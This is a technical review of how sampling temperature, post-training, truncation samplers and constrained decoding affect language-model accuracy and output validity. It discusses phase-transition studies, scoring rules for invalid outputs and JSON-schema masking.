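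The two training recipes differ in many ways. Teknium and colleagues trained the model on about 390 million tokens of example conversations, after removing badly formatted replies, and then added a light round of preference training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of example and preference training. In the preference stage, Meta excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a reply, because they occur in both good and bad replies and training would make them more and less likely at the same time. A model that collapses fails to produce the end token, so this choice might matter at high temperature, but La Rosa's experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

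A simpler possibility is that Hermes-3 writes shorter answers, which give the sampler fewer chances to draw a stray token. None of its outputs hit the token limit on MMLU-Pro at T = 0.7, compared with 11% of Llama's. If stray tokens were equally likely at every step for both models, and any one spoiled the answer, Hermes-3's outputs would have to be about a third as long as Llama's to explain the difference in surviving answers. La Rosa has published the token count of every output, so this is easy to check.

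*POLARIS*, by An, Xie and colleagues, reports a similar shift within one model, Qwen3-4B. On competition mathematics, the model's accuracy was stable up to about T = 1.4, and its output became noisy from about 1.55. After 800 steps of further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, the range of temperatures with stable accuracy had moved upwards. An and colleagues explain that the training makes rewarded patterns more probable and so narrows the distribution. They also sampled the training solutions at temperatures of 1.4 to 1.5, so the model may have learned to cope with those temperatures.

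### How the two causes combine

The sampling and training accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Improbable tokens explain how an output breaks down, and training helps explain how often a given temperature produces those tokens.

The earlier toy calculation shows how improbable tokens and training can both matter. With 128,000 tail tokens at T = 1.3, a 400-token answer has almost no chance of avoiding the tail if the good token leads by 20 logit units. If training raises the lead to 25, the chance becomes 80%. With a sampler that removes the tail, the chance is 100% for either lead. Training should therefore make a large difference under plain sampling and very little under strict truncation.

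Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B behave in this way. Under plain sampling at T = 1.3, Hermes-3 leads 26% to 7%. With top-nσ, Llama leads 49% to 39%, much as it did at T = 0.7. If post-training had protected Hermes-3 in some way unrelated to the tail, such as by making it more likely to finish its answers, some of its advantage should have remained after truncation.

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: the base model, Meta's instruction-tuned version, and a version DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning. The table shows how many points each lost on MMLU's science and mathematics questions when the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0.

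| Version | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Trained for long reasoning | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Training reduced the accuracy loss with either sampler, and top-p reduced it for every version. The gap between the base model and the reasoning model shrank from 10.5 points to 3.4, as the toy calculation would suggest. Each underlying accuracy has an uncertainty of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 points, so the pattern is more reliable than any single number. The reasoning model loses the least accuracy even though it writes the longest outputs, so a low chance of error at each step can outweigh the effect of length. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning model's branching factor was lower than an ordinary instruction-tuned model's, even at the same position in the text.

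*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) says that instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both make a model more certain of its predictions but worse at predicting human text. It concludes that even large models accumulate errors over long passages, and that either truncation or post-training can keep the text coherent.

If post-training only multiplied every logit by 1.25, the tuned model at T = 1.25 would have exactly the same probabilities as the base model at T = 1. Actual post-training changes the logits of some tokens far more than others, which may be why two versions of one base model can differ so much.

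La Rosa does not claim to have found what makes a model fragile. La Rosa tested no base models or series of checkpoints from a single training run, and did not measure how much more likely the right token was than the others. Measuring this in Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B on the same texts would test the explanation directly. Post-training may be only part of the cause, since the other models also differ in their original training data and architecture.

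### Larger models and thinking mode

The thirteen models answered in English, without worked examples, and with thinking mode off, so they did not write a long private chain of reasoning before answering. In a small check with 25 questions per test, Qwen3-8B with thinking on did as well on GSM8K at T = 1.3 as at 0.7, but its MMLU-Pro score fell 10 points, from 56% to 46% (interval 2 to 20 points). With thinking off, it had lost only 3 points. La Rosa's results for robust models may therefore not carry over to thinking mode.

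Roush and colleagues provide some evidence on long reasoning. With six models on recent competition mathematics, top-nσ scored 40.2% at T = 1.3 and 39.6% at T = 1. They also had ten models of 1 to 120 billion parameters write long stories. With top-nσ, the text was about as good at high temperature as at T = 1, while looser sampling produced incoherent text. Larger models thus seem to benefit from truncation in the same way.

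Another of their experiments shows that prompt length also affects fragility. They hid 16 short entries in novels of up to a million tokens and asked for the value of each. At T = 1, the choice of sampler made little difference. At T = 1.5 and a million tokens, top-nσ retrieved 75% of the values, top-p 59% and plain sampling 48%. Under greedy decoding, the model's uncertainty about the first token of the answer, measured as entropy, grew from 0.02 with 8,000 tokens of text to 0.37 with a million. A less certain model gives the right token a smaller lead in probability over the others, so a temperature that works with a short prompt can fail with a long one for the same model.

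## Whether drift and collapse are separated by a sharp boundary

Pandey and colleagues describe stylistic drift at moderate temperatures and collapse at high ones as two kinds of instability. They took no measurements between T = 1.0 and T = 2.0, so their test cannot show whether a boundary separates drift from collapse. The two could also be ends of one scale, along which text moves steadily further from the model's most probable answer.

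### Wording and accuracy in the same outputs

Renze and Guven measured both wording and accuracy in GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, as they raised the temperature in steps of 0.1. They planned to go up to 2.0 but stopped at 1.6, where accuracy had reached zero. They tracked drift with six measures of text similarity. Some count shared words or the edits that turn one text into another, and one compares meaning.

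Up to T = 1.0, only similarity fell. A statistical test for differences in accuracy between these temperatures gave a p-value of 0.996, so chance alone would almost always produce differences at least as large. Above 1.0, similarity and accuracy both fell fast.

On a graph, the accuracy scores seem to form two regimes with a boundary near a temperature of 1.0, partly because of how the answers are graded. The grading program reads only the final answer, so the explanation before it can vary a great deal without lowering the score. Accuracy starts to fall only once the variation damages the reasoning or the format. Similarity falls with any change in wording, whether the new word is a harmless synonym or nonsense. Its faster fall above 1.0 means that the outputs were changing more quickly, but not necessarily in a new way. Accuracy also fell gradually, over about 0.6 units of temperature,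 rather than in a single step.

The answers themselves, not just their wording, began to vary at temperatures well below 1.0. In a larger run with 1,000 questions from ten exams, Renze and Guven found significant differences between temperatures on two exams, one in analytical reasoning and one in mathematics. They traced these differences to how consistently GPT-3.5 answered individual problems. At T = 0, it tended to get a problem right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. From 0.1 upwards, its results on the same problem were more mixed, but its average over all problems hardly changed.

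### Unstable labels and stranger stories

Newer models show the same instability in their answers. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, used language models to categorize product reviews and release notes for app updates. They ran each model three times at several temperatures and recorded the F1 score, which measures how well the labels match those of human experts, and the consistency rate, which measures how often the results stay the same from run to run.

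| Consistency rate | T = 0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, app updates | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Mistral Large, app updates | 0.973 | 0.828 |
| Mistral Large, product reviews | 0.911 | 0.611 |

GPT-4.1's F1 score on app updates was also almost unchanged, at 0.657 and 0.650. Nowak and colleagues describe the loss of performance across the models as slight, even where consistency dropped. At T = 2.0, however, outputs often strayed so far from the required format that the researchers could not identify a label and excluded those outputs from the analysis.

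Nowak and colleagues observed that departures from the format became more frequent as randomness increased and were worst at 2.0. The loss therefore seems more gradual than sudden, although these results could also be read as three stages: stable labels, unstable labels and no labels. The researchers don't report how many outputs were unreadable at each temperature, so the shape of the decline between 1.5 and 2.0 is unknown. Some of Mistral Large's inconsistency at 1.5 may already have come from broken formats.

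Drift can continue to T = 2.0 without a collapse if sampling excludes the tail of improbable tokens. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2.0. They limited sampling to the 50 most probable tokens because text quality would otherwise have deteriorated quickly. Thirty-six people each rated five of the stories on five-point scales.

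The ratings changed slowly. For each unit of temperature, the stories were rated about 0.31 points more novel and about 0.24 points harder to follow, or roughly half a point on each scale over the whole range. Both effects were only just statistically significant, and the average story was still easy to understand. The wording, by contrast, already differed a great deal from the greedy-decoding story at low temperatures, and temperatures above 1.0 did not necessarily make it differ more.

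The top-k limit probably explains why these stories held together, but it would not have protected every task. With an even stricter limit of ten tokens, Mistral 7B still lost nearly all its arithmetic accuracy at T = 2. A story can continue with almost any of 50 plausible words, while a sum usually has only one right digit at each step. The same random draw can therefore cause drift in a task that tolerates it and collapse in one that does not. A higher temperature makes both more common.

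### Rule-breaking that rises in a straight line

Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, found a straight-line relationship between temperature and compliance, though only at temperatures below 1. With a sharp threshold, compliance would hold steady and then drop. The study placed models in 14 scenarios with simple rules, such as never revealing a secret key or replying with a set phrase when the user gives a cue, and used a short program to check each reply.

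The average pass rate of the base version of Llama 2 7B declined linearly, by 12.4% in total, as temperature rose from 0 to 0.9. The test used 1,695 cases, each run 32 times.

Sharp thresholds for individual test cases can't fully explain why average compliance falls in a straight line. They could produce that line if each case flipped from always passing to always failing at its own temperature, and those temperatures were evenly spread. But at T = 0.9, the model passed 224 cases every time and failed 266 every time, while the other 1,205 (71%) had mixed results, so compliance on those was a matter of probability.

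The test's pass rate could understate the loss of a required format. Half of the rules are prohibitions, which garbled text breaks only if it happens to contain the forbidden words. It would otherwise fail only the rules that require a particular reply. The experiment also stops before the temperature range in which most chat models collapse, so it is evidence that the decline starts gradually but not that it continues that way.

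### How a smooth change can look like a cliff

Accuracy can fall steeply without a second mechanism, because an answer consists of many tokens and a serious error in any one of them can ruin it. Suppose that a model's chance of making such an error is 0.01% per token at T = 1.0 and triples with every rise of 0.1. This error rate rises smoothly, with no point at which the model's behaviour changes. If the error rate is e, the chance that an answer of n tokens is intact is (1 − e)^n, as in the toy calculation.

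| T | Error rate per token | Intact 10-token answers | Intact 300-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 0.03% | 99.7% | 91% |
| 1.2 | 0.09% | 99% | 76% |
| 1.3 | 0.27% | 97% | 44% |
| 1.4 | 0.81% | 92% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1.6 | 7.3% | 47% | almost 0 |
| 1.7 | 22% | 8% | almost 0 |

The longer answers look safe at T = 1.0 and have almost disappeared by 1.5, roughly the pattern Renze and Guven found for GPT-3.5. At 1.3, the error rate is still below 0.3% and has been rising at the same relative pace up to that point, although the last column alone might suggest that something breaks at about that temperature.

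All-or-nothing scoring also makes the boundary look sharper. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) warn that a metric with jumps can make a smooth change in behaviour look like a sudden transition. They cite earlier work that made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. A parser that accepts or rejects whole answers is such a metric, because it gives a score of zero both to an output with one misplaced bracket and to pure noise.

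Like the toy calculation, this one leaves out recovery and feedback. Recovery lowers the rate of ruinous errors, which moves the fall to a higher temperature. Feedback could more plausibly produce a real threshold. Below some temperature, a text might usually return to sense after a stray token, and above it, each stray token might lead on average to more than one further stray token. The table shows only that a steep curve alone cannot establish that such a threshold exists.

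### What a phase transition requires

Several physicists have asked whether language models undergo a phase transition in the strict sense. A phase transition is an abrupt, qualitative change in a large system as a control parameter varies, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation when it is hot enough. Strictly, some property must also become singular (jump, kink or grow without limit) as the system's size goes to infinity. A change that stays smooth even in that limit is a crossover.

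Researchers cannot study an infinite system, so they measure the same quantity at several sizes and look for a trend. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) does this for an artificial language, using sizes from 16 to 4,096. For text from a language model, the natural measure of size is length.

Physical temperature affects the probability of a system's whole state, while sampling temperature affects the probability of one token at a time, given the tokens already drawn. Results from statistical physics therefore do not automatically apply to sampling, and any claim of a transition needs to be supported by measurements.

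### Repetition below, noise above

The most thorough size test on real language models is by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*. They had Pythia, a family of base models, generate text freely with no truncation, then replaced each word with its part of speech. Most of their results come from the 160-million-parameter model, but models with up to 2.8 billion parameters behaved similarly.

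Their main quantity, the integrated correlation, measures how strongly words far apart in a text depend on one another. For proper nouns it equals

τ = N × Var(m)

where N is the length of the text and m is the share of its words that are proper nouns. If distant words are nearly independent, the share becomes more uniform across texts as they get longer. The variance then shrinks in proportion to 1/N and τ levels off. At low temperature, by contrast, a text may loop on "The number of schools in the United States", which contains two proper nouns, while another loops on a phrase that contains none. Extra length does not bring these two texts any closer together, so τ keeps growing with N.

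In texts of up to 1,024 words and symbols, Nakaishi and colleagues found growth in proportion to N below T ≈ 1 and a levelling-off above it. They conclude that a phase transition at about T = 1 separates repetitive text from incomprehensible text. The transition was absent in the earliest stages of training and appeared as the models learned from natural text.

This boundary separates repetitive text from disordered text, not stylistic drift from collapse. Current chat models rarely repeat themselves at low temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that this is because text away from the critical temperature stays natural up to a certain length, which for modern models may be longer than users need. By the same reasoning, a short answer sampled above the critical temperature could end before the disorder appears, so a transition in very long texts would not determine the temperature at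 which a one-letter answer fails.

A study of a synthetic language raises doubts about the evidence. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built a language of 16 symbols whose sentences are generated from a branching tree of rules. Because the rules are known, they could calculate the exact probability of every next symbol and then apply a temperature, without a trained model. They measured how much knowing one symbol helps predict another as the distance between them grows.

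At every temperature they tried, this dependence faded as a power law, in proportion to the distance raised to a fixed negative power. Raising the temperature smoothly weakened the dependence and made it fade faster. They found neither the lasting long-distance dependence of an ordered phase nor a clear switch to the rapid, exponential fading of a disordered one. In physics, power laws are often a sign of a critical point, and Nakaishi and colleagues observed a power law at T = 1. But Kühn and Rosenow's result means that a power law alone is weak evidence for a critical temperature, because a tree of rules can produce one at any temperature.

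The growth of τ is harder to explain without a phase transition. If correlations fade with distance r as r^(−η), τ grows roughly as N^(1−η) when η is below 1 and levels off when η is above 1. A smooth rise in η could therefore stop τ from growing without a phase transition. But growth in full proportion to N, which Nakaishi and colleagues report at low temperatures, requires correlations that never fade. Kühn and Rosenow accept that their result does not rule out transitions in real language models, which have richer structure than a fixed tree.

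They also tested a strict grammar that gave most combinations of symbols a probability of exactly zero. Raising the temperature could not break those rules, because dividing logits by T never makes a zero probability positive. When they gave rule-breaking combinations a total probability of 10%, high temperature gradually eroded the structure. A trained language model resembles the looser version because it gives every token some probability, and a truncation sampler makes it more like the strict one.

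### A crossover and a shared critical temperature

Arnold and colleagues searched for transitions without first choosing a property of the text to measure. For each temperature, they compared the outputs just below it with those just above it and calculated how easily an ideal classifier could tell them apart. A peak in this score marks a temperature where the outputs change quickly. With the smallest Pythia model, one prompt and outputs of ten tokens, they found peaks at about 0.02 and 0.5. They describe the model as "frozen" below the lower peak, sensible between the peaks and random above the upper one.

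The upper peak is the one that resembles a collapse, and Arnold and colleagues write that it is "perhaps better described as a crossover". They saw a similar peak in a basic model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, independently of the others. This model cannot have a collective transition because its words don't interact. Its peak only marks the temperature range in which probability moves most quickly from common words to rare ones. The smooth formula in the toy calculation produces a similarly rapid shift towards the tail.

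The location of the peaks depended strongly on the prompt. Many prompts had a peak near T = 1, a peak well below it, or both. The experiment used outputs of only one length, so it could not test whether any peak sharpens in longer text.

In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) report a single critical temperature for models of very different sizes. They treat the tokens of a text as interacting spins, the tiny magnets in a physicist's model of a solid, and calculate an energy from the vectors that represent the tokens. The energy is low when the tokens are strongly related and high when they are disordered. They had Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages for 1,024 tokens.

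In all six model sizes, the energy rose with temperature until about T = 1.2, where the text changed from meaningful to nonsensical. The energy did not jump, so Sun and Haghighat classify the change as a second-order transition, the continuous kind that a heated magnet undergoes. Above 1.2, the energy stayed high in models with at least 7 billion parameters but fell in the smaller ones. Sun and Haghighat interpret this fall as the smaller models failing to recognise nonsense.

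The shared temperature appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that larger models kept following instructions at higher temperatures. Differences between the two experiments could account for this. Li and colleagues graded replies to instructions and used top-p at 0.9, while Sun and Haghighat measured the average disorder of free-running text. A model can complete a short task at a temperature that would eventually ruin a text of 1,024 tokens.

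Li and colleagues' size groups also mixed model families, whereas the six Qwen2.5 models all belong to the same family. Size did not explain the differences between La Rosa's models, but it may still matter within a family, as it seemed to for the Llama models that Yang and colleagues tested.

In Sun and Haghighat's analogy, the spins are tokens, so a larger system would be a longer text, not a larger model. Varying the number of parameters therefore can't replace varying the length of the text. Agreement between six models at one length makes 1.2 more credible as the temperature at which Qwen2.5 changes, but it does not show whether the change is a transition or a crossover.

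### The measurement that would decide

None of these physics experiments counted valid answers, but the size test would work for valid answers too, because answer length has a different effect if errors increase smoothly than if there is a phase transition. In the table of error rates, the share of intact 300-token answers falls from 91% to 9% between T = 1.1 and 1.4. For 10-token answers, almost the same fall happens between 1.4 and 1.7. Greater length moves the curve of intact answers to a lower temperature without making it steeper. At these error rates, each tenfold increase in length moves it by about 0.2. With a phase transition, the curves would become steeper as answers got longer and would converge on one temperature.

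A suitable task would vary the length of the answer but not its difficulty, such as copying lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers into JSON. Researchers would need to use plain temperature sampling, vary the temperature in steps well below 0.1 and count the valid answers at each length. La Rosa's models collapsed at lower temperatures on the test with longer answers, which fits the prediction that the curve shifts to lower temperatures as answers get longer. But the two tests also differ in difficulty and format, and the temperature steps are too coarse to compare the steepness of the curves.

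Researchers could also measure the error rate directly by adding up, at each step of a correct answer, the probability of all the tokens that would break it, and repeating this at many temperatures. If the smooth curve this produced predicted the share of valid answers at every length, a second mechanism would be unnecessary. If real answers failed much more abruptly than predicted, feedback would be the likely cause, and inserting stray tokens at different temperatures could confirm it.

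The boundary may be sharp within a single output, because the model conditions on its own earlier errors, even if the change across temperatures is gradual. In La Rosa's GSM8K test at T = 1.3, 51% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ran to the token limit and 45% contained the required closing sentence. Unless many outputs did both, very few did neither. One would expect this split if outputs that lose coherence seldom regain it and a higher temperature makes more outputs lose it.

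## How to score answers that break the format, and what enforcing the format changes

Researchers who test models at high temperature need a rule for scoring outputs without a valid answer. They can count these outputs as wrong, exclude them, or sample again until they get a valid one. When many outputs are invalid, the three rules can give very different scores for the same model.

### One set of outputs, three scores

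Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each. Forty of the outputs contain a valid answer, and 30 of those answers are right.

| Rule | Reported accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count invalid outputs as wrong | 30 of 100, or 30% | How often does one request return a usable right answer? |
| Exclude invalid outputs | 30 of 40, or 75% | How often is a valid answer right? |
| Sample again until valid | about 75%, with 2.5 attempts per question on average | How often is the system right if it can keep trying? |

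Beacon uses the first rule, which suits software that makes one request and has to use whatever comes back. The second rule measures the quality of the valid answers but leaves out the 60 requests that returned nothing usable. The third rule suits software that checks each reply and retries if it fails, but its score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Limiting retries lowers the score. With at most three retries, 87% of the questions would get a valid answer, and accuracy would be 65% if the rest counted as wrong.

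The second and third rules give the same accuracy here only because the example treats all questions alike. Suppose 50 of the questions are easy and 50 are hard. The easy ones produce 30 valid answers, of which 27 are right, and the hard ones produce 10, of which 3 are right. Exclusion still gives 75% because the totals are the same, but three-quarters of the answers it counts come from easy questions. Sampling again until every question has a valid answer gives both halves equal weight, and accuracy falls to 60%, the average of 90% and 30%.

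Reports that give the number of attempts, valid answers and right answers for each question let readers apply whichever rule they need.

### When the surviving answers look better

Some researchers use language models to generate survey answers in place of people. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) tested whether the results depend on how many people's answers are generated in one request. Each request gave a model the demographic profiles of one or ten people and required their answers as numbers in JSON. The European Social Survey required 19 numbers per person, and a US health survey required five. A single missing field or out-of-range number invalidated the whole request, which could discard the answers for all ten people.

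Qwen3.8-27B produced almost entirely valid output at T = 1.0 but not at 1.5.

| Valid requests, Qwen3.8-27B | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| European survey, one person | 99.9% | 91.3% (5,480 of 6,000) |
| European survey, ten people | 99.5% | 51.5% (309 of 600) |
| Health survey, one person | 99.9% | 97.3% (2,335 of 2,400) |
| Health survey, ten people | 100% | 65.4% (157 of 240) |

Output length probably explains much of the difference in validity between one-person and ten-person requests. If each person's answers failed independently at the one-person rate, 40% of the ten-person requests would produce valid output on the European survey and 76% on the health survey. The other model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave valid output for every request at the same temperature.

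Robinson excluded the invalid requests and compared the rest with human data, mainly by measuring the average gap between the correlations in the generated answers and those in the real ones. For Qwen's ten-person requests on the health survey, this gap fell from 0.418 at T = 1.0 to 0.236 at T = 1.5. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that a higher temperature makes the model a better source of survey data.

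Robinson warns against this conclusion, because the higher temperature also changed which answers passed validation. The third of requests that failed might have had much larger errors. Some kinds of noise can also lower the measured error. Qwen's answers are more strongly correlated than people's, and randomness weakens those correlations. Their average strength fell from 0.549 to 0.366, compared with 0.160 in the human data. A data set with no correlations would have an error of only 0.160, lower than Qwen's. Weaker correlations don't explain all of the improvement, since the pattern of stronger and weaker correlations also moved closer to the human one. But without the rejected answers, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement is real.

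Comparing only the people with valid answers in every condition keeps the mix of profiles constant, but it does not recover the lost answers and can leave too little data. On the European survey, each country started with 100 people, but this filter left the smallest country group with nine people in one run and none in another, so Robinson withheld the combined result. Robinson also flags every condition in which fewer than 99% of requests were valid or any output hit the token limit, so readers can see where data may be missing even when there is a score.

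### Invalid answers in two applied studies

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg used the third rule. They prompted six models to flip 20 coins and studied how random the sequences were. They counted a response with fewer than ten readable flips as invalid and tried again up to three times. They stopped at T = 1.5 because the text at higher temperatures was too random to read. The table shows the share of invalid responses.

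| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 17% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 24% | 31% | 30% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 33% |
| Llama 3 | 3% | 7% | 8% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 show the usual jump in invalid responses at high temperature, but most of GPT-3.5's responses were already invalid at T = 0.5. The ChatGPT models often replied that they had no coin or were not random number generators. These replies are coherent, so they have little to do with sampling unlikely tokens.

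Retrying works poorly when most responses are invalid. If 80% are, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time. It also works poorly at temperature zero, because a retry usually repeats the same text. In a separate sample of 100 responses from Gemma 2 under greedy decoding, every one was the same refusal.

That result conflicts with the 0% for Gemma in the table. Van Koevering and Kleinberg added the word "simulate" to Gemma's prompt to get around its refusals, so the two figures may come from different prompts. The parser could also explain the conflict. According to the paper, it collects every H and T left in the response after converting words such as "heads". If that description is literal, the parser would also collect the letters in "the" and "that", so a long refusal could pass as a sequence of coin flips.

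The main results cover only valid sequences, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg acknowledge that this may understate how hard it is to use a model as a random generator at high temperature. Their table of invalid responses lets readers judge the size of the problem.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, give no such figures. They compared ways of getting more varied answers, including sampling at a temperature of 1.3 and their own method, prompting in several languages. In one task, the models had to name exactly ten people in a profession. At 1.3, the models often gave too many or too few names, or formatted them inconsistently. Wang and colleagues write that they excluded the high-temperature results from this task for that reason, but their tables leave out only the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and include the other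 three.

Dropping a condition hides more than dropping individual outputs does, because readers can't see the failure rate or the quality of the usable outputs. It also affects the comparison, because high temperature was a baseline for the new method. In a multiple-choice task that the researchers kept, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were more varied at T = 1.3 than with the other existing method they tested. That variety is hard to interpret without checking the answers, because choosing letters at random would also produce varied answers.

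### Constrained decoding, step by step

All three rules deal with invalid outputs after they occur. Constrained decoding prevents most of them. The user supplies a grammar or a schema, which is a description of the fields that a JSON object must contain and the type of each. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

1. It works out from the text so far which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
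2. It masks all the others by setting their logits to minus infinity.
3. It applies the softmax, which gives masked tokens a probability of zero and makes the probabilities of the permitted ones add up to one.
4. It draws a token and adds it to the text.

The software can compute the permitted tokens for each grammar state in advance, so the first step becomes a quick table lookup (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Preparing the grammar can take longer. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that the program XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema. Another program, Outlines, averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds depending on the model and took up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema.

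In the earlier example with logits of 4 for "A", 2 for "B" and 0 for "Well", the mask removes "Well". Temperature still affects the choice between "A" and "B".

| T | "A", masked | "B", masked | "Well", masked | "Well", unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.090 |

When tokens that would break the format are masked, the output is valid at any temperature, but as T rises the choice among the allowed tokens approaches a uniformly random pick. Masking before or after dividing the logits by T gives the same result, because masked logits are set to minus infinity, and minus infinity divided by T is still minus infinity.

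On Beacon, a mask that permits only "A" and "B" would remove the tail. The earlier calculation from Gemma's odds at T = 1.0 suggests that Gemma would score about 77% at T = 2.0 with the mask, instead of 18.67%. The remaining loss would come from noisier choices between the two letters.

### What a valid form can still contain

A grammar mask protects a one-letter answer much better than it protects free text. Inside a quoted JSON string, the mask permits almost any token, so the model can still sample very unlikely ones. At T = 2, a model writing its reasoning in a text field could produce noise, and the object would still be valid JSON. Preventing this takes a truncation sampler as well as a grammar.

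The JSON object is valid only if it ends. To close a string, the software has to sample a quotation mark, which is unlikely once the text has turned to noise. If the output reaches its token limit first, the program receives an incomplete object it cannot read, even though the grammar permitted every token. Numbers can cause the same problem because the grammar doesn't limit their length.

The grammar may also enforce only part of the required format. In another experiment, Robinson used constrained decoding at T = 1 to guarantee the JSON structure and each respondent's identity, but checked number ranges only afterwards. On a census survey about income and work, only 93.8% to 98.8% of the ten-person output was valid, although none of it hit the token limit.

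### How masking can change the answer

Masking can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose a model would start its reply with "A" 20% of the time, with "B" 10% of the time, and with a sentence of reasoning that always leads it to "B" the other 70%. Without a mask, it chooses "B" 80% of the time. A mask that permits only the two letters removes the reasoning, and the model chooses "A" two-thirds of the time.

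*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of constrained decoding for tool calls, credits Reddy and colleagues with a way to measure this kind of distortion. Masking and rescaling gives the distribution closest to the original one among all those that exclude the forbidden tokens. Here closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the permitted tokens had a total probability of m before masking, the divergence is

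D = −ln(m)

In the example with "Well", m is 0.984 at T = 1 and 0.910 at T = 2, so D rises from 0.016 to 0.094. In the example with reasoning, m is 0.30 and D is 1.2. A mask changes little if the model was going to use the format anyway, but much more if the model was going to write something else or if a high temperature has moved most of the probability to forbidden tokens.

### Two studies of small models

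Two studies from 2026 measured how enforcing the format affects accuracy, and they seem to disagree. *The Constraint Tax* compares a written request for JSON with the same request under a schema that permits only an answer. The main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. The paper does not state a sampling temperature.

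| Share of all outputs | Request only | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Valid object | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any object | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid object | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points when right answers in malformed objects counted, but by only one point when the answer had to be in valid JSON, because many of the earlier right answers were not. On arithmetic, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Right answers in any format fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, while right answers in valid JSON rose from 3.3% to 5.3%.

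A second test removes this ambiguity. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every object was valid with or without the constraint, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute meeting instead of a 30-minute one. The schema accepted any positive whole number as a duration, so neither the mask nor a validity check could rule out these errors.

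Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt, with greedy decoding throughout. Constrained decoding raised validity to 100% for every model, and content accuracy rose or stayed the same. The last column of the table shows the results with XGrammar.

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Content accuracy, unconstrained | Second figure divided by first | Content accuracy, constrained |
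|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column estimates accuracy among valid outputs, assuming invalid ones scored zero for content. The receipt task supports this assumption, because two models scored zero on it after writing prices as text, such as "$4.98", instead of numbers. The estimates almost match the constrained scores, so constrained decoding seems to have made more outputs readable without changing the quality of their content.

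The kind of task probably explains most of the disagreement. With a receipt, the model only has to copy the answers into the right fields, but an arithmetic problem needs intermediate steps, and an answer-only schema has no room for them. A smaller test in *The Constraint Tax* supports this explanation. Four models averaged 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and put the answer into the schema afterwards. The effect also depends on how well a model formats its answers without the constraint. SmolLM2, the largest model in the main test, formatted them so badly that the constraint improved its accuracy.

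Chavan also found errors that a format check can miss. One task required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3 0.6B called only the search tool, but its output was valid because the schema required only that there be at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Tests at higher temperatures

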